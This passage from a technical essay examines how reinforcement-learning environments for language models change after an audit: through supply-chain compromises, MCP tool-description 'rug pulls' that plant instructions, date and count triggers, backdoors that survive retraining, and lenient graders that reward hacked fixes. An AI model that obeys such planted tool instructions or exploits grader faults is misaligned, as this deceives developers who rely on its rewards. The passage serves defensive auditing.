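The LiteLLM attack also seems to have begun with moved tags. Trivy is a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses, and LiteLLM's developers ran it in their automated release process. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* explains that attackers extracted an access token from Trivy's GitHub set-up in late February 2026. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to move 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the GitHub Action that runs the scanner. PyPI attributes the LiteLLM attack to a mutable reference to this Action. LiteLLM's release process ran the altered scanner and exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and the harmful versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI five days after the attackers moved the tags.

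The attack then reached the data vendor Mercor, which confirmed to Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan could not establish how the group had obtained the data, and Mercor didn't answer questions about the claim. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

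These reports describe stolen data, not altered environments, but theft can lead to alteration. LiteLLM's developers had credentials stolen on or soon after 19 March, and by 24 March the thief had used them to publish a version of the package that attacked other people. Credentials stolen from an environment supplier could likewise let a thief publish a new version of an environment to the supplier's customers. Stolen source code would also reveal which addresses and packages the environments fetch, which an outsider would need to know to attack a private environment through a lapsed domain.

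The altered versions in these attacks were available only for hours. The table takes the time window for the reviewdog Action from CISA, the figures for LiteLLM and Telnyx (a second package that the attackers altered) from PyPI, and the Trivy figures from Docker's *CVE-2026-33634*. The last column gives each period as a share of a four-week training run.

| Altered software | Available for | Share of a four-week run |
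|---|---|---|
| reviewdog/action-setup, March 2025 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 0.3% |
| LiteLLM package, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | 0.4% |
| Telnyx package, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | 0.6% |
| Tags of setup-trivy, March 2026 | About 4 hours | 0.6% |
| Two Trivy container images, March 2026 | About 10 hours | 1.5% |
| Tags of trivy-action, March 2026 | About 12 hours | 1.8% |

If every rollout installs its own packages, only the rollouts that start during the attack receive the altered version. Those may be less than 1% of the run, and the environment is back to normal before anyone inspects it again. But if the developer builds a container image during the attack, every later rollout from that image contains the altered package, even after the registry has removed it.

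Attacks on less popular software could last much longer. Thousands of people could have noticed something wrong with LiteLLM, and PyPI received 13 reports about it. Password theft also tends to be detected. If an attacker altered a rarely used package so that certain wrong answers passed a test, PyPI might receive no reports. Attacks on packages are not rare. A later LiteLLM notice, also titled *Security Update*, describes a campaign in May 2026 that published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm (the JavaScript registry) and two on PyPI.

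### Environments and tools on the supplier's servers

Some suppliers keep an environment's code on a server they run and give the buyer only an address and a password. The model sends its actions to the server, which returns the observations and perhaps the reward. In a hosted version of the invoice task, the auditor would see the instructions and the server's replies to twenty series of actions, but not the tests or the set-up script. The supplier could then correct a test, upgrade a package or move to a cheaper database without the buyer noticing. An intruder on the server, or the company that rents it to the supplier, could also make changes.

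A buyer who downloads an environment can compare its current files with the audited ones. If the supplier hosts the environment, the buyer can compare only its replies. The supplier may include a version number in each reply, but the buyer has to trust the supplier to update it whenever the code changes. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes, which would help with planned upgrades but not with changes made by an intruder or by a package that updates itself on the supplier's server.

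An environment can also depend on an outside server even when the developer holds the rest of the code. Senghaas and colleagues trained their model to answer difficult questions by searching the web. The search tool sends the model's query to Serper, an outside search service, and returns a numbered list of results, and the model can open a page by choosing its number. If the search ranking changes, the same query and the same choice of result 3 can open a different page. The correct answer in the dataset stays fixed while pages appear and disappear, so a question can become easier, harder or impossible. The developer may accept some of this variation in a web-search task because the model will face it in real use.

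The tool descriptions that a model reads can also change after an environment is approved. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools. When a program connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The program normally passes this list to the model, which uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call and how. The server can return a different list the next time the program requests one. The protocol lets a server send a notification when the list changes, but a dishonest operator can set up the server not to send it.

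Suppose the invoice task includes a tool called "find_invoice", and the auditor approves the description "Returns the invoice with this number." A month later, the server returns a longer description under the same name, with an added instruction to read a certain settings file before every search. Whoever runs the server can make this change, and a program that asked for approval only when it first connected may not ask again. Security researchers often call this a rug pull. In training, the new description changes the model's observations from the first turn of every rollout, even if the model never uses the tool. The buyer could detect the change by saving the approved definitions and comparing them with the server's current ones at each connection. That comparison would miss a change to the tool's code if the description stayed the same.

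There appears to be no public record of a confirmed victim of a changed tool definition, but attackers have targeted the add-ons that agents use. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for online services. A skill is a package of instructions or code that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The ClawHavoc skills were already malicious when they entered the marketplace, so a stricter admission audit might have stopped them, and the campaign isn't evidence that approved add-ons later changed. The LiteLLM attack is closer to that danger, because many of its victims had used the package safely for months and ran the harmful version only because they had never specified which version to install.

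## How can an environment whose files never change behave differently later?

A developer who had fixed LiteLLM at an older version would have avoided the harmful release. But unchanged code can also start to behave differently if it contains a trigger, a condition such as a date or a count that changes what the code does. Saboteurs can write triggers, but many are accidental, such as the expiry date of a certificate that a test relies on.

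In the function B(F, D, W, t, s), a change in the clock t or the stored state s can activate a trigger even if the files F, the dependencies D and the outside content W stay the same. The function also needs a sixth input, h, for the machine that runs the environment, because the auditor's computer may differ from the training cluster. Code can respond only to inputs it can read, so an auditor can rule out some triggers by checking whether the environment has any way to read the clock, keep a record between rollouts or examine the machine.

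### Dates

A date trigger works only if the code can read the current date. Day.js, a JavaScript library for dates, can turn a date into a phrase such as "4 months ago" by comparing it with the current date. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests that reproduce reported bugs, includes a bug report that lists this phrase as the expected output for a fixed date. The phrase is correct for only about a month. One agent's test worked because it also set the test's clock to 22 August 2020. Without that step, the test would have stopped working within weeks, even though nobody had edited it.

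Expired certificates are a common cause. A certificate is a file that lets a program confirm who it is communicating with, and projects often keep a few among their test files. Users of Guix, a package manager that lets people rebuild old software from the same source, still run into failures when these certificates expire. Guix's *gnutls 3.6.12 fails to build* concerns an encryption library whose test certificates expired on 24 October 2020, so the test that uses them fails on any later date. The Guix manual, quoted in Guix's *time-bomb with openssl-1.1.1l; failure of time-machine 2022-03-19*, suggests setting the computer's clock back before the build. Ludovic Courtès, a Guix developer, wrote in 2023 that there was no bullet-proof way to avoid the problem.

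These failures are drift in the broad sense defined earlier, but Buchanan and colleagues' narrower definition would exclude them because nothing outside the task has changed.

A test on Debian, a widely used version of Linux, indicates how common such failures are. *MBF* (2024), a mailing-list post by the Debian developer Santiago Vila, describes building the packages for the next release with the clock set to 10 June 2028, the estimated end of that release's support. Around 50 packages had date problems. Debian has tens of thousands of packages, so this is well under 1% over four years, far below the 1.2% to 3.5% a month estimated earlier for drift in benchmarks and container builds. The risk for a whole environment may be higher, because it may install dozens of packages and its own tests may contain dates too.

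New cases keep appearing. Debian's *Building packages in the future* (2025) reports 11 more packages from a later rebuild, and another package that had lost its earlier fix. A few of the packages began to fail on 1 January 2025. Debian's release managers consider a failure that will occur during a release's support period serious enough to delay the release. Debian's directory of build logs for such packages contains 30 from a single day in February 2026.

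openSUSE, another version of Linux, runs similar tests. Its developers often set the clock to 2038, because many programs store the time as a count of seconds in a 32-bit number that runs out on 19 January that year. openSUSE's *reproducible builds status 2022-08* (2022) covers 14,481 packages and has notes on a dozen that fail in 2038, including the file-copying tool rsync. DeMaio (2026), in *Open-Source Community Tackling Y2K38 Epoch*, reports failures in compilers and Python libraries as well. No current training run will last until 2038, so the certificates matter more here.

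An openSUSE developer estimated that 90% of the date failures he had found broke only the tests (openSUSE, 2018). He had looked only at builds, which probably raised that share. A broken test is a minor problem for people who use the software, because the program still works. In a training environment, however, the tests are often the grader, so a broken test changes the reward.

An audit can set off a date trigger by changing the clock, but this takes some care. Vila changed the clock of a whole virtual machine after removing the programs that would have corrected it. Some packages then failed only because they contacted real websites, whose certificates appeared to have expired. Lighter tools give a single program a false time. *Themis* (2026), a paper on testing file systems, points out that one of them, libfaketime, doesn't change the timestamps that the operating system writes to disk.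 A Linux feature can give a group of programs its own clocks, but it doesn't cover the calendar date, according to another Debian (2025) post.

The auditor also has to choose which dates to try. Testing only the last day of the planned training run will reveal an expired certificate but may miss a test that fails only at the end of a month. For four weeks of training, trying the reference solution on every date takes only 28 runs. This would catch most faults that cause correct work to be rejected on particular days, but not a grader that starts accepting wrong answers. If the developer uses the environment again next year, the auditor needs to try new dates.

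### Counts

A count trigger needs a record that survives from one rollout to the next. In the invoice task, that record is the folder of earlier test results that all rollouts share. Suppose each rollout adds 5 megabytes and the folder has room for 50 gigabytes. After 10,000 rollouts the folder is full, the tests can't save their results, and the grader gives every repair a reward of 0. The number 10,000 doesn't appear anywhere in the code. A cache, which stores results for reuse, can fill up the same way.

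An auditor who runs the task 50 times, or even 5,000 times, finds nothing wrong, because the environment behaves exactly like one with unlimited space until the folder is full. The usual statistics would be misleading here because the first 5,000 runs aren't a random sample of all the runs. If 5,000 randomly chosen runs showed no fault, an auditor could be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about 0.06% of runs. But if the developer goes on to run 100,000 rollouts, the folder will be full for at least 90% of them.

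The table gives the chance that an auditor who runs the task in early March on a separate computer will see each trigger at least once.

| When the invoice task misbehaves | Chance of seeing it in 50 runs | Chance of seeing it in 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 April onwards | 0% | 0% |
| After run 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Only on the training cluster | 0% | 0% |
| In one run in 1,000, at random | 5% | 99% |

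More runs help only with the random fault. For the others, the auditor has to change the input, for example by filling the shared folder with dummy results before running the reference solution. That takes one run instead of 10,000, but the auditor has to know that the folder exists.

If each attempt leaves files behind, a larger disk only postpones the failure. In some of the Terminal-Bench tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, the reference solution or an agent reached the memory or disk limit in a single attempt. Where a limit was too tight, they raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed, which helps if every attempt starts with an empty disk.

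Many developers start a fresh container for every rollout, which removes some of this risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents this way in *Arctic-SWE*. Deleting the container after a rollout also deletes any counter stored inside it, so the next rollout starts from zero. But a counter survives if it is stored in a shared folder, as in the invoice task, or on an outside server that adds one each time a new container contacts it.

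A counter shared across tasks grows much faster than a separate counter for each task. In one experiment in *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues trained on 160 tasks with five rollouts per task in each pass, for up to 230 passes. A separate counter for each task would have reached only 1,150. If all 160 tasks had used one server, its counter would have gained 800 per pass and reached 10,000 during the thirteenth. This was a stress test, and most training makes fewer passes over more tasks. But if a supplier served several customers from one server, the counter could reach 10,000 even sooner, and an auditor at one of those customers wouldn't know how high the count already was.

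There appears to be no published case of a training environment with a deliberate count trigger. If such a trigger ran on a supplier's server, the buyer couldn't set the counter, so an audit could test the trigger only with the supplier's help.

### Chance and the machine

A random trigger needs a source of random numbers or some other unpredictable input, such as the order in which programs finish. Strictly speaking, the environment's behaviour b doesn't change, because b includes the probability of each result, and those probabilities were the same on the day of the audit. It can still look like a change during training, because a rare result that the auditor didn't see may first appear weeks later.

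Ordinary tests often have faults of this kind. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a paper on repairing unreliable tests in industry, describes tests that change a setting shared by the whole program. If two of them run at the same time, one can overwrite the other's value and cause that other test to fail. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a proposed fix, which the benchmark had marked as wrong, passed one test run after failing all the others. The researchers found no difference in set-up that could explain the result and didn't isolate the cause.

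A trigger can also depend on the machine, if the code can read details such as the number of processors. One Terminal-Bench task depends on the machine by accident. The company Z.ai found that the task's software compiled in parallel on every processor it detected, which could take more memory than the container had. Buchanan and colleagues list this among the problems Z.ai repaired. Such a task could pass an audit on a small computer and fail on a large training server without any change to its files.

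Ding and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how often the machine affects test results. They reran the tests six times for each of 1,929 archived attempts by coding agents. In 23 cases, all six runs differed from the archived result. Seven of those differences disappeared on a second machine, so the first machine probably caused them. Those seven are about 0.4% of all the attempts, though the sample wasn't random and came from a single research project. An auditor who compares results from two machines should therefore expect a few differences per thousand even if the environment hasn't changed.

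Machine details can also be used as a deliberate trigger. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates that a library can behave normally except when it detects an agent's environment. An audit would set off such a trigger only if the auditor ran a real agent on the same platform and with the same settings as in training. Running the reference solution on a laptop could miss it.

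### Packages with trigger dates in 2027 and 2028

In November 2025, the security company Socket documented a real case of delayed sabotage. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages published between 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, and downloaded 9,488 times. Most of them help programs use databases, and they worked correctly. Each database package also contained a date, 8 August 2027 in one and 29 November 2028 in others. After that date, every database query has a 20% chance of shutting down the whole program. On average the crash would come at the fifth query, so a busy program would fail within seconds.

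The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, was for programs that control industrial machinery. From the day it was installed until 6 June 2028, it again had a 20% chance of shutting down the program at each operation. Starting 30 to 90 minutes after the program launched, it also made 80% of commands to the machinery fail silently, so the program continued as if they had worked.

Pandya reports that Socket told NuGet about the packages on 5 November, and they were still available when the post appeared the next day. NuGet has since taken them down, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*. The two later dates haven't arrived yet, so the database packages can't have crashed anything through this mechanism unless a computer's clock was wrong.

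These packages combine several of the conditions described above, though they weren't aimed at language-model training. An auditor who ran a database package 5,000 times in 2025 would have seen no crashes. Moving the clock past the trigger date would have revealed the fault within a few queries. To see Sharp7Extend's silent failures, the auditor would have needed to keep the program running for up to an hour and a half, while a reference solution may finish in a few minutes. A fresh container wouldn't have prevented these failures in long rollouts, because the delay restarted each time the program started.

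In training, the silent failures would do more harm than the crashes, because a developer can discard a crashed rollout, but a command that does nothing and reports no error can cause correct work to score zero.

Retraining the model may not help if the faulty component is still there. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) used a flaw in one component of the training system to plant a backdoor in models that learn to play Atari games. The backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, survived full retraining. Language models are very different, but a developer who finds an input that triggers a backdoor would still need to repair the environment before retraining.

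### Finding triggers by reading the code

An auditor who reads the code doesn't have to wait for the date or count that triggers a change. Some accidental triggers are easy to find this way. For example, a certificate's expiry date is written in its file. Lintian, Debian's tool for checking packages, may gain a test for expired certificates. A contributor to Debian's *MBF* (2024) noted that the proposed test compares expiry dates with today's date but could use a future date instead. That would catch certificates due to expire without running anything, but it would miss a test that expects the text "4 months ago".

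Deliberate triggers are harder to find. In the NuGet packages, about 20 lines were malicious, among thousands that worked as advertised. Socket found them with the help of an automatic scanner before the 2027 and 2028 trigger dates, but the packages had already been public for at least ten months. An auditor would have to search a similar amount of code in every package an environment installs.

Security researchers call malicious code that runs only under a hidden condition a logic bomb, and they have tested automatic detectors on Android apps. One detector, TriggerScope, looks for conditions that depend on inputs such as the time, then checks whether the code behind them performs an operation from a list of sensitive ones. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, built their own version and ran it on more than 500,000 apps.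 They could reduce the false-positive rate to 0.3%, but only through measures such as removing 90% of the sensitive operations from the list, which makes the detector miss any logic bomb that uses a removed operation. Samhi and Bartel doubt that the method can find every logic bomb in a large collection, but they think it can help a person find suspicious code faster.

*Difuzer* (2021) describes a detector that also looks for unusual behaviour and treats sensitive operations as only one sign among many. Its developers note that researchers share no clear definition of a sensitive operation, and that there was no public set of confirmed Android logic bombs for comparison. Samhi and Bartel published a collection of 68 apps with triggers the same year. Without a large set of known cases, it is hard to estimate how many logic bombs a detector misses, even if its false-alarm rate is low.

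A list of sensitive operations would probably work worse for graders than for phone apps. An app that sends a text message only after a certain date looks suspicious. In a grader, the harmful operation may be giving a reward of 0 or 1, which every grader does, usually after checking several conditions. It may be more useful to check which inputs the code reads. Sorting a list, for example, gives code no obvious reason to read the date, so an auditor could investigate any code that does. This check is less helpful for the invoice task, which requires comparing dates. It would also flag many ordinary packages that read the clock to measure delays or label their logs.

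Even a perfect detector needs access to the environment's code. If the supplier hosts the environment, the buyer can't read that code, change the server's clock or clear its stored state. The supplier could let an independent auditor do all three on a copy of the server, but the buyer would then have to trust that the copy matched the server used in training.

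## What happens when the grader depends on something outside the environment?

A model can often work around a changed package, but not if the change affects the grader, because the grader usually runs after the model has stopped. Graders depend on many things outside the environment. Some tests download web pages or send requests to public test services, and some graders install software from a package server before running the tests. Other graders send the finished work to a language model and use its verdict as the reward. A fault in any of these can change the reward, even if the model saw exactly what the auditor saw.

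### Web pages, test services and package servers

Several of the faults that Poolside repaired in SWE-bench Verified arose because the tests depended on something outside the environment. One task comes from Sphinx, a documentation generator, and its tests request a page from the website w3.org. The site began to refuse the request with error 403, so correct solutions failed. Poolside changed the task to accept the refusal.

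Eight other tasks come from Requests, a Python library for making web requests. Their tests call httpbin.org, a public service that sends back predictable replies for testing such software. Under heavy load, it can return a temporary server error instead. Poolside now runs a local substitute next to the tasks and keeps the public site as a fallback. Graders also hit the registry rate limits described earlier. An auditor who runs the tests once would probably see neither problem.

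A grader can also misuse an outside service that works properly. Buchanan and colleagues describe several tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants, in which the grader called an extra grading service under the wrong condition and rejected correct reference solutions.

These faults all lowered rewards, but the broken build in overfull-hbox, described earlier, raised them because it left the grader without a correct answer to compare against. After the repair, the task's pass rate fell more than that of any other repaired task.

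How a grader responds to missing information can matter more than the fault itself. Suppose the website with the holiday table in the invoice task stops working. The grader could report an error, and the developer could then discard the rollout. It could also fail every repair, or skip the holiday test and accept every repair that passes the other tests. The worst case is probably an empty page that the grader reads as a table with no holidays. The grader would then check for due dates that ignore holidays, so it would reject correct repairs and accept some wrong ones.

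### What a faulty grader teaches

The simplest version of group-relative training, described at the start, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The result, Aᵢ, is called the advantage of rollout i. When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is still zero.

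Suppose six of eight repairs to the invoice task handle holidays correctly and two ignore them. The table shows what a model would learn from the same eight rollouts under each way of handling the broken website.

| Holiday website and grader | Reward for the six correct repairs | Reward for the two wrong repairs | Advantage of each correct repair | Advantage of each wrong repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
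| The site works | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| The site is down and the grader fails every repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The site is down and the grader skips the holiday test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The site returns an empty page and the grader assumes there are no holidays | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The model learns nothing from the second and third rows. In the last row, the advantages are the same size as in the first row but have opposite signs, so training encourages the model to ignore holidays as strongly as it would otherwise have discouraged it from doing so.

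More generally, if a share p of the group scores 1, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). If a wrong repair is the only success in a group of eight, its advantage is +2.65. For a model that passed overfull-hbox at the average rate of 53.3%, each undeserved pass would have had an advantage of about +0.94. With the repaired grader and a pass rate of 36.7%, the same output would have had an advantage of about −0.76.

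These conclusions don't depend on the exact formula. Poolside compares each reward with the length-weighted average of the other rewards in the group, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts had the same length, two successes would get +0.86 each and six failures −0.29 each. If all eight rewards were equal, every attempt would still get zero.

During a grader outage, the model can still learn from other parts of the reward. Poolside gives −0.1 to a rollout that contains a malformed tool call or stops too early. If the grader gives every other rollout 0, that penalty is the only difference within the group. Poolside's formula keeps it at −0.1. But if one rollout in eight were penalized, a formula that divides by the standard deviation would turn the −0.1 into −2.65, as large as the penalty for the only failure among eight attempts. The model would then be trained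 strongly to avoid these errors without learning anything about the task.

Partial outages, such as the errors from httpbin.org, usually do less damage than a selective fault. If a quarter of correct repairs fail at random, a correct repair still earns 0.75 on average and a wrong one earns 0, so the model still learns to make correct repairs, but more slowly. But the failures may not be random. If short attempts tend to finish together and overload the service, while long attempts finish later and get through, training will favour long attempts. Zarov and colleagues warn about false zeros of this kind.

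Grader faults can also affect how often the model trains on a task. Poolside first measured how often its initial model solved each task. It dropped tasks the model always or never solved, and sampled the others in proportion to 1 minus the pass rate. If a task's grader was down throughout this measurement, the task would be dropped. But if the grader rejected enough correct work to cut the measured pass rate from 75% to 25%, the task would look harder than it is, and its sampling weight would triple. The filter also can't remove a task whose grader fails later, during training.

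### Judge models behind an unchanged name

Tests can't easily grade a research report or an explanation, so some developers give the work and a list of criteria to a second language model, called a judge. Poolside avoids using judges in reinforcement learning by relying only on tests, checks on the state of the container and exact matches to numerical answers. Developers who use a judge often send requests to a model name through another company's interface. That name is a mutable reference if the company can change the model behind it.

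*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several possible changes, including further training, a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each request), and quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found large differences in how the two versions answered the same questions.

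More recent monitoring suggests that undisclosed changes are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or piece of a word) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The researchers found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. If they tracked every service for the whole period, that is at most about 5 changes per 100 services each month, similar to or slightly above the earlier estimates of drift for benchmark tasks. Some of the changes may have been too small to alter a judge's verdicts.

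A grader that uses a model with public weights can still change if another company runs the model. Such models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked about the changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured how much changing the judge's version affects scores. It compared old and new versions of three judges on the same machine-learning research proposals. The exact weights were fixed, so any difference had to come from the judge or from chance variation in its answers. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on a small test set, but the difference on the larger set was small enough to be chance.

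The change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was much worse. The new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still read the proposals and wrote a specific explanation for each, so an auditor who read only the explanations might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model could still tell good work from bad in a code-review test. A developer therefore needs to test a new judge with the prompt and tasks used in training.

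With group-relative rewards, a new judge that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the advantages, because the software subtracts the group's mean. If the new judge ranks the rollouts differently, some advantages change sign, and the model learns to write what that judge scores highly. A judge like Mistral-Small 3.2 would give all eight rollouts the same score in many groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. If scores were independent, this would happen in about 56% of groups (0.93⁸). In most of the others, one or two rollouts would differ from the rest, perhaps by a single point, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn that difference into a large advantage.

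A uniform shift in scores does matter if the grader converts them into passes and failures. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If every score fell by 133 points and the pass mark stayed the same, for example, every rollout that had passed by less than 133 points would fail. The study used one hosting platform, and the platform's software may have contributed to some of the shifts.

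A change in the judge can be hard to notice during training, because rewards rise both when the model improves and when the judge becomes more lenient. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tells these causes apart by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, which a change in the model being judged can't affect. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

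Freezing the judge's weights prevents these changes, but its verdicts can still become unreliable. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when it grades different kinds of cases. This is likely in training, because the model's answers change as it learns. None of the rollouts count as altered, since the environment hasn't changed, but the auditor's sample of twenty rollouts becomes less and less informative about how the judge handles the current ones.

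### Dated versions and retirement

Some providers offer dated names that refer to one saved version of a model. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 is one such name, while gpt-5-mini is an alias that OpenAI can point to another version. A dated name is safer for a judge, but it eventually stops working. When OpenAI retires a model, it promises to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation, and it keeps the model available until an announced shutdown date.

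*Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for gpt-5-2025-08-07, about 16 months after the date in its name. One user asks which model the undated gpt-5-mini will refer to once its dated version is shut down. *Deprecation notice*, an earlier notice reposted on the forum, lists several versions dated March 2025 that were due to shut down on 23 July 2026, also after about 16 months. Undated names can disappear too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* includes gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest in its May 2026 notices.

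These periods are long enough for a training run of a few weeks, provided the developer checks the shutdown date first. They are a bigger problem for an environment the developer plans to reuse in two years. The developer will then have to choose a new judge, and a newer judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successive releases of the MiniMax M2 models as judges and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next.

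A provider can also replace a retiring model automatically. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades for standard GPT-4o deployments on Azure from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before their retirement. Automatic replacement keeps an application running, but a training run is usually better off if requests to the retired model fail. The developer can then pause the run, whereas a replacement model would continue to return plausible scores. This only helps if the grader reports the failed request as an error rather than a score of 0.

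### Why false credit is harder to notice

When a grader starts rejecting correct work, the average reward usually drops and the reference solution may fail. A grader that starts accepting wrong work raises the average reward, which the developer hopes to see.

A grader can accept many wrong answers without anyone noticing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* examines recorded attempts used to train an open coding model, which the model's developers had kept because the code passed the tests. The audit ran 873 of these solutions alongside the known-correct ones, and 19.4% behaved differently in a situation that the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, but a language model that reviewed them judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of them removed security checks from a login service. In a second training set, the share judged wrong was 5.4%.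 No person checked these judgements. The tests had probably been too lenient from the start, so the figures don't measure how often graders change after an audit.

It is less clear how much harm such errors do. The same paper cites an experiment with GRPO on short Python exercises in which lenient tests changed the final score on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring about loopholes the model seldom uses, but it provides little evidence about a fault that mainly rewards rollouts with one particular feature.

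Asking another model to look for false credit isn't dependable either. In the same audit, a model judged whether newly written tests would block known wrong solutions. Even after the researchers removed tests that rejected the correct solution, 16 of the 42 approvals they could check by running the code were wrong.

Rerunning the reference solution revealed the fault in overfull-hbox because the broken build affected that solution too, but this check can't reveal that a grader has only become more lenient.

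Selective false failures can become harder to see over time. If the grader rejects repairs that use a certain library call, the model learns to avoid the call and the average reward recovers. A developer who looks at the reward a week later may see only a brief dip. False credit causes no dip. When one rollout in eight exploits the fault and earns the only reward, its advantage is +2.65. When four exploit it, each of those four has an advantage of +1. When all eight do, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, as they would be if the model had learned to do the task perfectly.

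## What do pinning and sealing guarantee, and what do they leave open?

Developers often can't tell from rewards alone that a grader has become more lenient, so preventing changes to an environment is safer than hoping to notice them later. They can do this by pinning and sealing. Pinning fixes which exact files and packages an environment uses. Sealing restricts or fixes what the environment can read while it runs, including the network, the clock and any records from earlier rollouts. In the function B(F, D, W, t, s, h), pinning keeps F and D as they were on the day of the audit and sealing does the same for W, t and s, but neither fully controls h, the machine.

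If a developer held all six inputs constant, nothing could alter a rollout, but the environment would keep every fault the auditor missed.

### From a version number to a private copy

Pinning a package by its version number is the weakest form of pinning. In the invoice task, this would hold the date package at one version, but the time-zone package it depends on could still change.

Some version numbers in a dependency list allow a range of versions instead of pinning one. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains npm's notation. The entry "7.5.4" means exactly that version, but "~1.21.0" accepts anything from 1.21.0 up to 1.22.0, and "^8.3.5" accepts anything from 8.3.5 up to 9.0.0. When a developer adds a package, npm writes the "^" form by default. An auditor who sees a list of these numbers could easily assume that every version is fixed.

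A lockfile is stronger because it lists every package that the installer chose, including dependencies of dependencies, with the exact version and usually a digest of each file. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match its digest. With SHA-256, a common type of digest, the chance that a changed file matches by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a file on purpose. A lockfile for the invoice task would therefore fix the time-zone package as well as the date package.

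He and colleagues point out two limits of lockfiles in npm. First, only the application at the top of the dependency graph uses its lockfile, so a package can't pass its own lockfile on to the projects that install it. Python packages have a similar limit, which matters for environments that developers install as packages from a registry. A developer should make a lockfile for the whole training set-up and not rely on one from the environment's author. Second, whoever generates a new lockfile gets the newest versions that the version ranges allow, so an engineer doing routine maintenance could replace packages that an auditor had approved.

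A lockfile for Python packages doesn't cover the operating system or the Python interpreter, which usually come from a base image named in the container's recipe. If the recipe identifies the image by a tag, such as "debian:12", a later build can get a different image. If it uses a digest, the build gets exactly the same image or fails. But the digest covers only the base image. If the recipe then installs a compiler, Debian's package manager normally fetches whichever version is current.

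A dated archive solves this problem for system packages. Debian keeps one at snapshot.debian.org, with copies of its packages from past dates. A recipe that uses the archive for 2 March gets the compiler that was available that day, even if someone runs it in October.

All of these methods identify the right content but rely on other people to store it. If a registry deletes version 2.8 of the date package, the build will fail. That is better than silently installing version 2.9, but the developer still can't use the environment. A private copy removes this risk and also works for files that have no version number, such as the table of public holidays. The developer can save the table on 2 March, record its digest and change the tests to read the saved file.

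At a large scale, private copies become necessary even if nothing on the registry ever changes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek runs containers and virtual machines for training agents. The platform can start more than 5,000 of them a second. If each one downloaded a single package from a public registry, that would be 300,000 downloads a minute. LiteLLM, a popular Python library, normally gets about 1,700 a minute.

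### How two benchmarks pin their tasks

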